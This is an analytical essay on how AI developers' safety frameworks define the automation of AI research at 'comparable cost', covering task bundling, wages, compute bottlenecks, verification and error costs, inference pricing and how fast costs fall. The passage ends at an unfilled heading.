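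The argument from weak links applies less to attacks than to production, which matters for safety. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert, and expects the tasks left to people to delay the largest economic gains. But an attacker needs to break only one link, so AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could do great damage to a financial system. The case for waiting until AI can do the whole job before counting a level as reached is therefore much stronger for a level about AI research, which requires producing something, than for one about cyberattacks.

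### The job changes while AI takes it over

The job in the ten-task example stayed the same while AI took over nine tenths of it, but real jobs rarely stay the same. Autor and colleagues compared official American descriptions of occupations from 1977 and 1991 and found that tasks had changed within occupations whose names had not. In their model, changes in tasks accounted for 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which a study that counted only job titles would have missed.

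Such changes happen partly because the cheapest way to do a task depends on the tasks next to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does only the analysis, somebody has to check the result, but if AI also writes the draft, the data scientist can skip that check and review only the draft.

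Suppose a person would do the analysis for 10 dollars. AI would do it for 2 dollars, but checking it separately would cost 9, so by the simple cost rule the person keeps the task. Now suppose AI is already drafting the report, which needs a check anyway. Adding the analysis to the same request costs 2 dollars, plus perhaps 3 for the greater risk that the whole thing fails and somebody has to redo it. The analysis then goes to AI, even though a person would be cheaper for that task alone.

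To look for this pattern, Demirer and colleagues matched records of AI use to lists of the steps in various kinds of work. AI did steps in unbroken runs far more often than chance would predict, and among similar steps, it was more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it also did. One weakness is that a language model supplied the order of the steps for ordinary occupations, but the runs also appeared in business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves. In their model, a person checks the end of every run, so it describes how a team might come to do little besides checking. It doesn't describe full automation, which requires AI that nobody needs to check.

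Whether AI replaces a worker also depends on how easily a company can split up the job. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on the cost of separating the tasks it can do from the rest. Radiology is the standard example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but according to a Princeton summary of the argument, the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels. Radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases, and hospitals have found it hard to separate that work from reading scans. AI researchers' tasks may be similarly hard to separate, since the person who ran an experiment often knows best why its result looks suspicious.

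Companies can also regroup tasks into different jobs before AI takes over any of them. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that AI can change which tasks belong in the same job just by helping workers pass on context, so that less is lost when one worker takes over from another.

What counts as "the work of any team", in Google DeepMind's definition, therefore changes over time. Suppose AI takes over nine of a research team's ten tasks, and the team fills its time with nine new ones, such as supervising AI agents and designing tests for them. If the team's work means what its members now do themselves, AI can do almost none of it, because they have handed over the tasks it does well. If it means everything the team delivers, including the tasks AI has taken over, AI can do about half. If it means the ten tasks the team had when Google wrote the definition, AI can do 90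 per cent. Google probably intends something closest to the second reading, but even then a team that keeps finding new work for its people would not count as replaceable. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the American think tank EIG, makes the general point that a job is not a checklist of tasks to cross off, because the remaining tasks may expand and new ones may appear.

### Pay changes too

The reference worker's cost can change, just as her tasks can. In Autor and colleagues' model, computers and people are perfect substitutes in routine work, so the wage for that work falls to the price of the computing that could do it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) extends the idea to a world in which computers can do everything. Restrepo, who has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that reproducing any kind of work takes a finite amount of computing and that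 the supply of computing keeps growing.

In that world people can still earn wages, because computing is scarce and a person who does a task frees some of it for other uses. But a worker's wage can't stay above the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If AI needs 200,000 hours on a chip to do what a researcher does in a year, and an hour costs 2 dollars, that limit is 400,000 dollars a year. In Restrepo's model, when AI does the most computing-intensive part of a worker's job, the market brings her wage to exactly this limit, which makes the costs of the worker and the AI comparable.

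There are two paths to that point. In the first, AI becomes able to do the work while computing is still too expensive, so companies wait. They automate the worker's last task only when the cost of doing it with AI equals her wage, so her pay does not drop suddenly. In the second, computing is plentiful, but AI needs a better algorithm to do the last task. The people who can do that task become scarce and expensive. When the algorithm arrives, their pay falls abruptly to the cost of the computing.

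The second path means that a company applying a replacement definition may get a different result on price depending on when it compares costs. Suppose a team costs 10 million dollars a year because nobody else can do its work, and a new model can do the same work for 4 million. At first the AI costs 40 per cent as much as the team. Once the team's pay has fallen to 4 million, the AI costs 100 per cent as much, although it has not changed. Either figure would presumably satisfy Google DeepMind. Anthropic's factor of 5 leaves still more room, so the exact timing matters less.

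Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can also rise when AI takes over some of their tasks, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. If that happens to AI researchers, the AI that replaces them can be more expensive and still count as comparable in cost. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers with different mixtures of skills and find large, uneven effects on earnings when the tasks within jobs change. For example, an AI model might lower the earnings of a researcher who is paid mainly for writing code while making a colleague with good judgement more valuable.

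Restrepo's results describe a competitive economy in the long run. Pay inside one laboratory could take years to adjust, so an assessor who must decide this month would have to use the salaries the company pays now. His work is more useful as a warning against treating those salaries as a fixed benchmark.

### Replacing researchers without adding computers

Even if AI meets the definition and a laboratory can have as many artificial researchers as its computers will run, those researchers still need computing for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental computing as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, data, and the computing needed to train and run models.

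Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can stand in for computing power. They start from an AI that is a perfect substitute for human AI researchers, which is close to the condition in a replacement definition. In their model the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F(K, L)^λ

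Here K is the computing used for research, L is research labour, human or artificial, and F combines the two into research effort with elasticity σ. θ is a constant, φ reflects whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of the AI, which increases L and speeds up the next improvement.

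If σ is above 1, this loop can produce explosive growth with no new chips, as long as φ + λ is also above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing caps research effort. For example, if labour and computing count equally in F and σ is 0.5, an infinite number of free researchers would only double research effort. With σ below 1, explosive growth would require φ to exceed 1, meaning that each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers alone could then already have caused explosive growth.

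The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, based on 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to staff. This means that when computing became 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory used about 2.6 per cent more of it per employee, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. For example, good researchers might save computing by designing small experiments that answer the same question as large ones.

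Counting experiments instead of raw computing gave a very different answer. As the best models grow, an experiment at nearly full scale uses more computing, so a laboratory may have a hundred times as many chips and still run no more experiments of that kind. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

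The disagreement is hard to resolve with these data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was a third of the computing used for training at every company in every year. This weakens the second estimate most, because the assumption holds constant the number of full-scale experiments a laboratory can run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

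The baseline estimate also has problems. Laboratories bought more chips partly because investors gave them money to train larger models, and purchases made for that reason provide little evidence about whether chips can replace researchers. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing in another way, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements, although they describe this result as qualitatively similar. When they used only the years from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that included values below 1. The data also end before AI did much of the research, and AI systems doing research might be better or worse than people at saving computing.

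Restrepo's forecast is more moderate than Whitfill and Wu's optimistic case. In his model, fully automated science speeds up technological progress, but progress then keeps pace with the supply of computing and does not explode. The forecasts differ largely because Restrepo assumes that the computing needed to reproduce a scientist's work settles at a fixed amount, whereas in Whitfill and Wu's model better algorithms keep reducing it. Falling costs of running AI at a given level of ability would support Whitfill and Wu's assumption, at least for as long as the costs keep falling.

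Google DeepMind is concerned about a thief who has the model and enough computing power, and how much is enough also depends on σ. If labour and computing are good substitutes, the thief might need little more than the chips to run the artificial researchers. If they are strong complements, the thief would also need a large supply of chips for those researchers' experiments, which few thieves other than governments and rival laboratories have.

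## What "comparable cost" has to include

Google DeepMind does not say which expenses count towards "all-inclusive costs" for either the team or the AI, and including different expenses can change the result severalfold.

### What a researcher costs

Salary is the easiest expense to find, but it may be a minor part of what a worker costs. A hypothetical AI researcher gets $300,000 a year in salary and $400,000 in shares. Her employer also spends $80,000 a year on insurance, pension contributions and payroll taxes, $100,000 on her share of her manager's time, and $30,000 on her office and equipment. Recruiting her cost $120,000, which is $40,000 a year if she stays for three years. The total is $950,000 a year, more than three times her salary.

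Some of these figures are debatable. If the company's share price has tripled since it granted her the shares, they are now worth 1.2 million dollars. Accounts normally keep the value on the day of the grant, but a replacement definition should use what the company would have to offer an equally good researcher today. The company also wouldn't save the whole 950,000 dollars if she left, because it would still have the building and probably the manager. If the manager then spends his time directing AI agents, that time becomes part of the AI's cost.

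The largest expense may be the computing that researchers use for experiments. Suppose a team of ten costs $10 million in pay and overheads and spends $90 million on computing for experiments. An AI system could replace the people for $40 million but would need the same experiments. The AI costs four times as much as the team if the comparison leaves out the experiments, but only 30 per cent more if it includes them ($130 million against $100 million).

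The word "all-inclusive" suggests counting the experiments, but that makes the cost clause very easy to meet. If Anthropic's factor of 5 applied to these totals, the AI itself could cost 410 million dollars, or 41 times as much as the people it replaced, and still qualify. It makes more sense to leave out the computing that both sides need and count only the difference. If the AI needs twice as many experiments as the team to reach the same result, the extra 90 million should count toward its cost.

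### The cost of an accepted piece of work

On the AI side, the price of one attempt says little, because some attempts fail and somebody has to find out which. The cost of one accepted piece of work is

C = (a + k)/p + e

where a is the inference cost of an attempt, k is the cost of checking it, p is the chance that the checker accepts it, and e is the expected loss from errors that pass the check. Dividing by p accounts for failures, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average.

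*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version. It divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of a correct answer and compares the result with the cost of a human expert. It can leave out the cost of checking because its test questions have known answers, which a research team seldom has.

A task that takes a person two hours at 80 dollars an hour costs 160 dollars. Each AI attempt at it costs 20 dollars in inference and 40 in checking. Leaving undetected errors aside for now, if the checker accepts 50 per cent of attempts, each accepted piece costs 60/0.5 = 120 dollars, which is less than the person costs. At 25 per cent, it costs 240 dollars. Even with free inference it would cost 160 dollars, the same as the person, because each accepted piece would still need four 40-dollar checks on average. With inference at 20 dollars, the AI breaks even when the checker accepts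 37.5 per cent of its attempts.

The terms also affect one another. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* points out that a shorter response from a software tool can lead to extra calls if it leaves out something the AI agent needs. Cutting the cost of each step may therefore raise the cost of the whole task.

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of tasks from 44 occupations, shows how much checking can add to the cost of using AI. On average, a task cost 361 dollars when a professional did it, and reviewing a model's version cost 86 dollars. An attempt by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, cost less than a dollar, 474 times cheaper than the professional, but graders preferred its work to the professional's only 39 per cent of the time. If an expert reviewed one attempt and redid the task whenever the model's version was worse, the work became only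 1.18 times cheaper than without AI. If the expert kept asking for new attempts, it became 1.63 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 per cent of comparisons, repeated attempts with review cost nearly twice as much as paying the professional, although each attempt alone was 5,172 times cheaper.

These figures somewhat understate how well the models compare with professionals. Graders might have found a model's attempt usable even when they preferred the professional's version, and the study did not count the cost of checking the professional's work, which many employers would also review. The study also priced the experts' time at the median wage for their occupation, although they were unusually experienced. Using a higher wage would barely change the cost ratios, because the same wage determines the cost of review, so nearly all costs on both sides would rise in proportion.

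The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model may do half of its tasks reliably and never manage the other half, in which case repeated attempts at the hard ones waste money. A sensible company would hand a task to a person after a few failures. In the 160-dollar example, trying the model once and then falling back on the person costs on average 60 + 0.5 × 160 = 140 dollars at a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, and 180 dollars at 25 per cent.

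That arrangement may save money, but it isn't full automation. Full automation would require AI to do the checking too, except for any review the company already gives a human team's results.

AI checking costs money as well. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a cheap model write short financial briefs and a stronger model check every figure in them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and the final briefs had no errors with either method.

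### Errors that pass the check

Undetected errors are easy to leave out of the comparison because they cost nothing on the day the company accepts the work. In the 160-dollar example, AI with a 50 per cent chance of acceptance saves 40 dollars on each piece. If 2 per cent of accepted pieces contain a hidden error that costs 2,000 dollars to fix, the expected loss is also 40 dollars a piece, which cancels the saving. People make hidden errors too, and if the person's work had the same error rate, the 40 dollars would be added to both costs and the AI would still be cheaper.

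Lijo proposes reporting the cost of an error above which using AI stops being worthwhile, which is the saving per task divided by the increase in the error rate. He applied this to an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4, an early model, handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0 per cent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 per cent. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the increase of 24.5 percentage points in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so using the model was worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer took less time than that.

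Careless checking makes AI look cheaper because each check costs less and more of the work passes. If the checker in the 160-dollar example spends 10 dollars on each attempt instead of 40, and accepts 80 per cent of attempts when only 50 per cent are sound, the apparent cost falls from 120 dollars to 37.50. But three in every eight accepted pieces are faulty. If each fault costs 500 dollars, the expected loss is 187.50 dollars per accepted piece, which raises the true cost to 225 dollars.

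The same thing happened when Lijo misled an AI reviewer about how reliable the drafts were. An error appeared in 30 per cent of them. The reviewer let no errors through when he told it the true rate, but when he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it checked much less, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. By the values he had set, this saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes of later repairs. The experiment used one reviewer model and errors that he had planted, so the exact figures may not apply to other work.

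A company can stop checking the AI's work once errors are rare enough, but it has to check a lot of work to establish that. In one of Lijo's examples, checking a draft takes five minutes on average, and an error takes ten minutes to fix if the checker finds it and ten hours to undo if nobody does. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85 per cent of drafts are faulty. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is lower than that, the company needs to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. The cost of those checks is part of the AI's all-inclusive cost, at least in the first year.

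The expected loss from mistakes is especially hard to estimate for research. A wrong figure in a brief may waste ten hours of a client's time, but a false result about how to train models could misdirect a laboratory for months, and nobody would know how much was lost until afterwards. *GDPval* left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, although graders put roughly 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures in that category.

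### Building the system, and training the model

Somebody has to connect AI to the company's data, tools and permissions before it can do a team's work, and maintain those connections afterward. These costs are mostly fixed, so they add less to the cost of each task as the system does more work.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which tasks were worth automating with computer vision, given the cost of building and running the system. In one example, a bakery has five bakers who each earn 48,000 dollars a year and spend about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera and a trained model could in principle do the checking, but they would save the bakery at most about 14,000 dollars a year, far less than the system would cost. Across the American economy, the study found that at the prices of the time, automation made economic sense for tasks accounting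 for only 23 per cent of the wages paid for work that computer vision could do.

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because it describes systems that a firm had to build for one narrow purpose. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly measures the difficulty of such tasks by how many judgements a system must make and how many categories it must tell apart. Identifying animals, for example, may be a single judgement with 500 possible species. Unlike a system built for one firm, a general model rented by the token spreads its development cost over all its customers. But the bakery's problem could still arise inside a laboratory, if connecting AI to one small team's unusual tools cost more than the team did.

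Training a frontier model costs far more than connecting it to other systems, so including even a share of the training cost could decide the comparison. Whether to include it depends on what the comparison is for. A company that trains a model only to replace its researchers should count the full cost. If it trained the model for customers anyway, also using it for research adds no training cost, and someone who steals the model pays none. Google DeepMind says the level is meant to reflect what someone with unrestricted access to the model could do, so training costs are better left out.

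### Which price for computing

Even inference has several possible prices. In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic used the company's AI to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Willison (2026) noted that the computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, but that Anthropic's employees do not have to pay for it. The cost to Anthropic was presumably lower if the company makes a profit on each token.

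The price a customer pays can also be lower than what the AI costs to run. Downie's *the agent always cost this much* quotes GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, who admitted that a quick question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost a user the same, and that GitHub had absorbed much of the rising cost of inference. A customer judging by its subscription bill would have underestimated the cost of AI.

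A company that owns its chips can also count either the average cost of using them or the marginal cost, which is what one more hour of use adds. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* remarks that inference is practically free for such a company, apart from the electricity. That is correct for a small job on idle chips, but to replace a whole team for years, the company would have to buy chips or keep ones it might have sold, so the average cost is the better guide.

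If chips are scarce, even the average cost is too low, because a chip running an artificial researcher cannot also run an experiment or serve a customer. Suppose a laboratory spends one dollar an hour to own and run a chip that a customer would pay three dollars an hour to use. Using that chip for research costs the laboratory three dollars an hour. An economist would use this higher figure, and Restrepo's model values human work in the same way when computing is scarce. The lower figure would be appropriate for a thief whose chips have no better use.

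Speed is even harder to price. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of a year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, but the cost per finished task doesn't reflect how soon the work is done. If the AI does the two-hour task in ten minutes for 200 dollars, it is more expensive than the person, yet a laboratory that needs the result for its next experiment might gladly pay the extra 40 dollars.

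It seems better to leave speed out of the cost comparison, since Google DeepMind has a separate acceleration level that can account for it. The alternative is to subtract the value of the time saved from the AI's cost, but that value depends on what else is holding up the research, and it is zero for a task nobody is waiting for. The drawback of leaving speed out is that a very fast AI that costs slightly more than the workers might not reach the automation level for a while, even though its speed makes it more dangerous.

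### GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot software

In 2026, GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agents. AI agents wrote most of the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines of Rust code. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The AI bill was about $120,000.

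The 120,000 dollars covers inference but no staff time. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the project, also counted roughly three weeks of his own time (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). Teammates connected the new code to other software and reviewed the changes (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). They also worked on builds (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*).

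Most of the checking was automatic, since the new code had to pass tests GitHub already had for the old software. The AI bill doesn't include the cost of writing those tests. Jovanović points out that no person read all 800,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour and 150 dollars an hour, reading them once would have taken 2,000 hours and cost 300,000 dollars, two and a half times the AI bill. GitHub avoided most of that expense by accepting some risk that errors would pass the tests, and the cost of that risk will become clear only as the software is used.

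Toub estimated that without AI agents a whole team would have needed a year or two. With five engineers at an all-inclusive 300,000 dollars each a year, that would be 1.5 to 3 million dollars. Anthropic similarly says that rewriting a million lines of code used to cost 3 to 4 million dollars. Even if the omitted work by people at GitHub was worth 400,000 dollars, including it would more than quadruple the bill to 520,000 dollars, which is still only about a sixth to a third of the estimated cost without AI.

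The human figure is nonetheless a guess about a project that nobody carried out, and it comes from a company that sells the AI in question. GitHub might never have paid people to do the project, since *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. A definition based on replacing workers needs a firmer basis for comparison, namely work that a company already pays a team to do.

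A rewrite is also unusually easy to check, because the old program shows what the new one should do, as Engineer's Codex observes. Research into new model designs has no such guide, so its checking costs and hidden errors could be proportionally much larger. In GitHub's project, Toub directed the agents and his colleagues reviewed the results, so the work was not fully automated.

### How wide "approximately comparable" might be

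The table compares the cost of a hypothetical team, 10 million dollars a year, with the cost of AI that does all the team's work. Only the price of computing changes from row to row. Checking, errors and integration cost 3 million dollars in every row.

| How the company prices computing | Computing | AI's total cost | AI's cost relative to the team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity only, on chips it already owns | $2 million | $5 million | 0.5 times |
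| Average cost, including the chips | $5 million | $8 million | 0.8 times |
| List price | $12 million | $15 million | 1.5 times |
| Value in the best other use, when chips are scarce | $22 million | $25 million | 2.5 times |

All four rows fall within Anthropic's factor of 5, so the choice of price doesn't affect whether this AI meets Anthropic's cost condition. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the first two rows qualify, the third is doubtful, and the fourth probably fails. Google makes its own chips and rents out computing, so it could plausibly use any of these prices, including whichever gives the result it prefers. All the figures will change as inference gets cheaper.

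"Approximately" is better read as within a factor of two, or even three, than as within 20 per cent, because the choice of price alone can change the result fivefold. The wider limit also fits the purpose of the level. Good AI researchers are scarce, so a laboratory that cannot hire another good team at the usual price might well pay twice as much for an equivalent AI, and the resulting research would be just as dangerous as if the AI had been cheap.

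## How the cost of running AI changes, and what that does to the threshold

Any comparison between the cost of a team and the cost of AI goes out of date within months. AI is getting cheaper, yet the companies that use it most are spending more on it than ever. This is possible because "the cost of AI" can mean any of three prices.

The price per token is what a supplier charges for each small unit of text. The price of fixed performance is the lowest price, across all models, for work of a given standard. The frontier cost per task is what it costs to have the best available model do a task. Because people give better models harder work, that task may be much bigger this year than it was last year.

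Whether AI meets a definition based on replacing workers depends mostly on the price of a given level of performance. Once one AI system can do a team's work at 20 times the team's cost, the remaining question is how soon any system can do the same work for less.

### Price per token

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, an average of nearly threefold a year. Prices fell more slowly within a class of models, by a factor of about 1.9 a year for economy models (halving every 1.10 years) and about 1.6 a year for mid-range ones (halving every 1.55 years).

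Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work, because models differ in how many tokens they need. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task on the company's index of benchmarks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote only 27,000 for the same score. Solar Mini 4, a small Korean model, costs about five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, although their token prices are similar.

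The price per token can rise while the same work gets cheaper. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell less sharply than the number of tokens, to about a third.

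### How fast the price of fixed performance falls

The most recent large estimate is in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The paper calculates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates over three years. It measures cost per question rather than per token, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't look cheaper than it is if it uses many of them to answer.

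By one estimate, an OpenAI o3 model could correctly answer 75 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, at an average cost of 30 cents per question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold fall.

That example is extreme. Across all five benchmarks, the price fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. It fell by a factor of 7 to 10 a year for games and 16 to 19 for mathematics. The decline was fastest when a level of performance was new, at a factor of 75 a year, and slowed to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

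Other estimates vary widely. In 2025 Epoch AI found that prices per token were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. That estimate left out reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. By February 2026 Epoch AI no longer considered it ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks, and put the fall at very roughly a factor of 5 to 10 a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, used Artificial Analysis' data on cost per task and found a fall by a factor of 30.

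Even within one subject, the rate at which costs fall depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (Erol et al., 2025) found that the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 a year on another. The rate for research is unlikely to fall in the middle of that range.

Running AI gets cheaper for several reasons. Developers train small models on the output of large ones, so that a cheap model can match last year's expensive one. They also teach models to reason in fewer words. Better software gets more tokens out of the same chip, and each generation of chips does more calculations per dollar. The savings from the first two methods may not extend to a researcher's job. Epoch AI notes that small models trained this way tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also notes that below some size a model is probably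 too small for general work as an agent, however well its developer trains it.

For that reason, a factor of 13 looks too optimistic for the work of a research team. Nobody has a price series for that work, because no AI system has yet done all of it. A factor of 3 to 13 a year seems reasonable, though I would not put much weight on either end.

### Why the bill for the best model can rise

The cost per task at the frontier has moved differently. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether AI agents were getting cheaper or more expensive relative to the people who could do the same tasks. He notes that over about seven years, the largest models grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold.

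Ord's measure starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes half the time. He divides the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would need. If a model's horizon is two hours and such a task costs 30 dollars in tokens, its hourly cost is 15 dollars, regardless of how long the model takes.

Using a chart METR published, Ord put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour. Each model was cheaper than that at its most economical task length, from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Near the limit of their abilities, the models cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher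 hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially.

The evidence for the comparison with human pay is weaker. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of an older model, and Ord himself suspects that the true costs were several times lower. If they were a third as high, o3 at its limit would cost $117 an hour, slightly less than the engineer.

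The method can also overstate the cost of a typical task, because the costs on the chart work as spending limits. Suppose a limit of 10 dollars per task gives a model a horizon of one hour. Raising the limit to 40 dollars lets it finish some four-hour tasks, and those successes increase its estimated horizon to two hours. Ord's calculation then gives 20 dollars an hour, even if the model spends only 4 dollars on most two-hour tasks.

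A higher bill doesn't necessarily mean worse value, either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* observes that, up to a point, AI uses more tokens on longer tasks much as people spend more hours on them. If a one-hour task costs 6 dollars with AI and 120 with an engineer, a ten-hour task might cost 60 dollars with AI and 1,200 with an engineer. The AI bill is ten times higher but still 5 per cent of the human cost. Past that point, each further gain in performance takes more and more computing. Better models can handle longer tasks before reaching it, so a task that takes this year's best model past that point may be routine for the next one.

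Epoch AI adds that every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so his figures show what an ability costs when it is new, not a year later. This seems right, and it makes the two findings compatible, because an ability may at first cost more than almost anyone would pay and then become cheap. Ord accepts that people might have to wait for the price to fall. Any such wait would delay the point at which AI meets a replacement definition that includes a cost clause.

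### The discount on Gemini 4 Argon

A price can also fall without any technical progress. When Google DeepMind began rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to selected users in September 2026, it offered a 50 per cent launch discount. The model scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index, where it cost 1.99 dollars per task at the discounted price, compared with 3.26 dollars for GPT-6 Astra. At the standard price, the same model would cost 3.98 dollars per task, about 1.2 times as much as Astra.

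Suppose a future model can do all the work of a team that costs $10 million, and its only cost is computing, which comes to $30 million at list prices. If "approximately comparable" means within a factor of two, the model does not reach the level. With a launch discount like Argon's, it would cost $15 million and reach the level, then fall below it again when the promotion ended, even though the model would be equally dangerous throughout.

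List prices are therefore the wrong measure for this purpose. A discount to customers doesn't change what Google or a thief would pay to run the model. If Google instead found a way to run the model on half as many chips, its cost would halve, and that fall should count. Both Google and anyone who had stolen the model and the method could then run twice as many artificial researchers on the same number of chips.

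In the same results, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52, one point below the top model, Astra, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. If a model like Sol could do all of a team's work, the price of the top model would not matter. Otherwise, the company would have to pay the top price for at least the tasks that only the top model could do.

### How long until the costs are equal

Suppose a system can do everything a team does, but at R times the team's cost, and that the cost of the same work falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the AI costs R/gᵗ times as much as the team. The two costs are equal when gᵗ = R, so

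t = ln R / ln g

For a system that costs 20 times as much as the workers, this gives about 1.3 years if costs fall tenfold a year and about 2.7 years if they fall threefold. The time depends on the logarithm of the starting cost, so at a tenfold yearly fall, a system that costs 200 times as much as the workers reaches parity only a year later than one that costs 20 times as much.

The date a system reaches the threshold also depends on how the cost clause is worded. The table shows how many months pass before the same system meets each of three versions of the clause: Anthropic's limit of five times the workers' cost, equal cost, and a quarter of the workers' cost, which is one way to read "fraction" in Google DeepMind's 2024 wording.

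| Yearly fall in cost | Five times the workers' cost | Equal cost | A quarter of the workers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 months | 33 months | 48 months |
| 4.7 times | 11 months | 23 months | 34 months |
| 10 times | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| 13 times | 6 months | 14 months | 21 months |

Under a cost clause, when a model reaches the level therefore depends on how much it costs to run as well as what it can do. If costs fall by a factor of three to ten each year, the same model would reach the level 8 to 18 months earlier under Anthropic's wording than under a strict reading of "comparable".

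In practice, the cost would probably not fall steadily. If the pattern that Roodman and Bye found on benchmarks held for research, the cost would fall by two thirds in the first quarter and by less in each quarter after that. In that case, a system that started at 20 times the workers' cost would match it in nine or ten months.

Cheaper inference reduces only part of the AI's cost. The company must still pay to connect the system to its tools, and errors that slip through also cost money. Suppose these other costs equal half the team's cost and never fall. The cost of computing must then fall 39-fold for the AI to reach parity, from 19.5 times the team's cost to half of it. That takes 19 months if computing costs fall tenfold a year, or 3.3 years if they fall threefold a year. If the other costs equal the team's full cost, the AI reaches parity only if computing is free.

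The calculation also assumes that some system can already do all the work. Until one can, R has no value. The threshold therefore can't be reached before such a system exists, and the cost clause determines how long after that it is reached.

During that delay, a model can cross the threshold just by becoming cheaper to run. Google DeepMind's schedule of assessments does not clearly call for another one when this happens. The formula could also be used in reverse, to work out when to start preparing. A laboratory that needs 18 months to strengthen its security should start when AI costs about 32 times as much as the team if AI costs fall tenfold a year, or about 5 times as much if they fall threefold.

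### What could slow the fall

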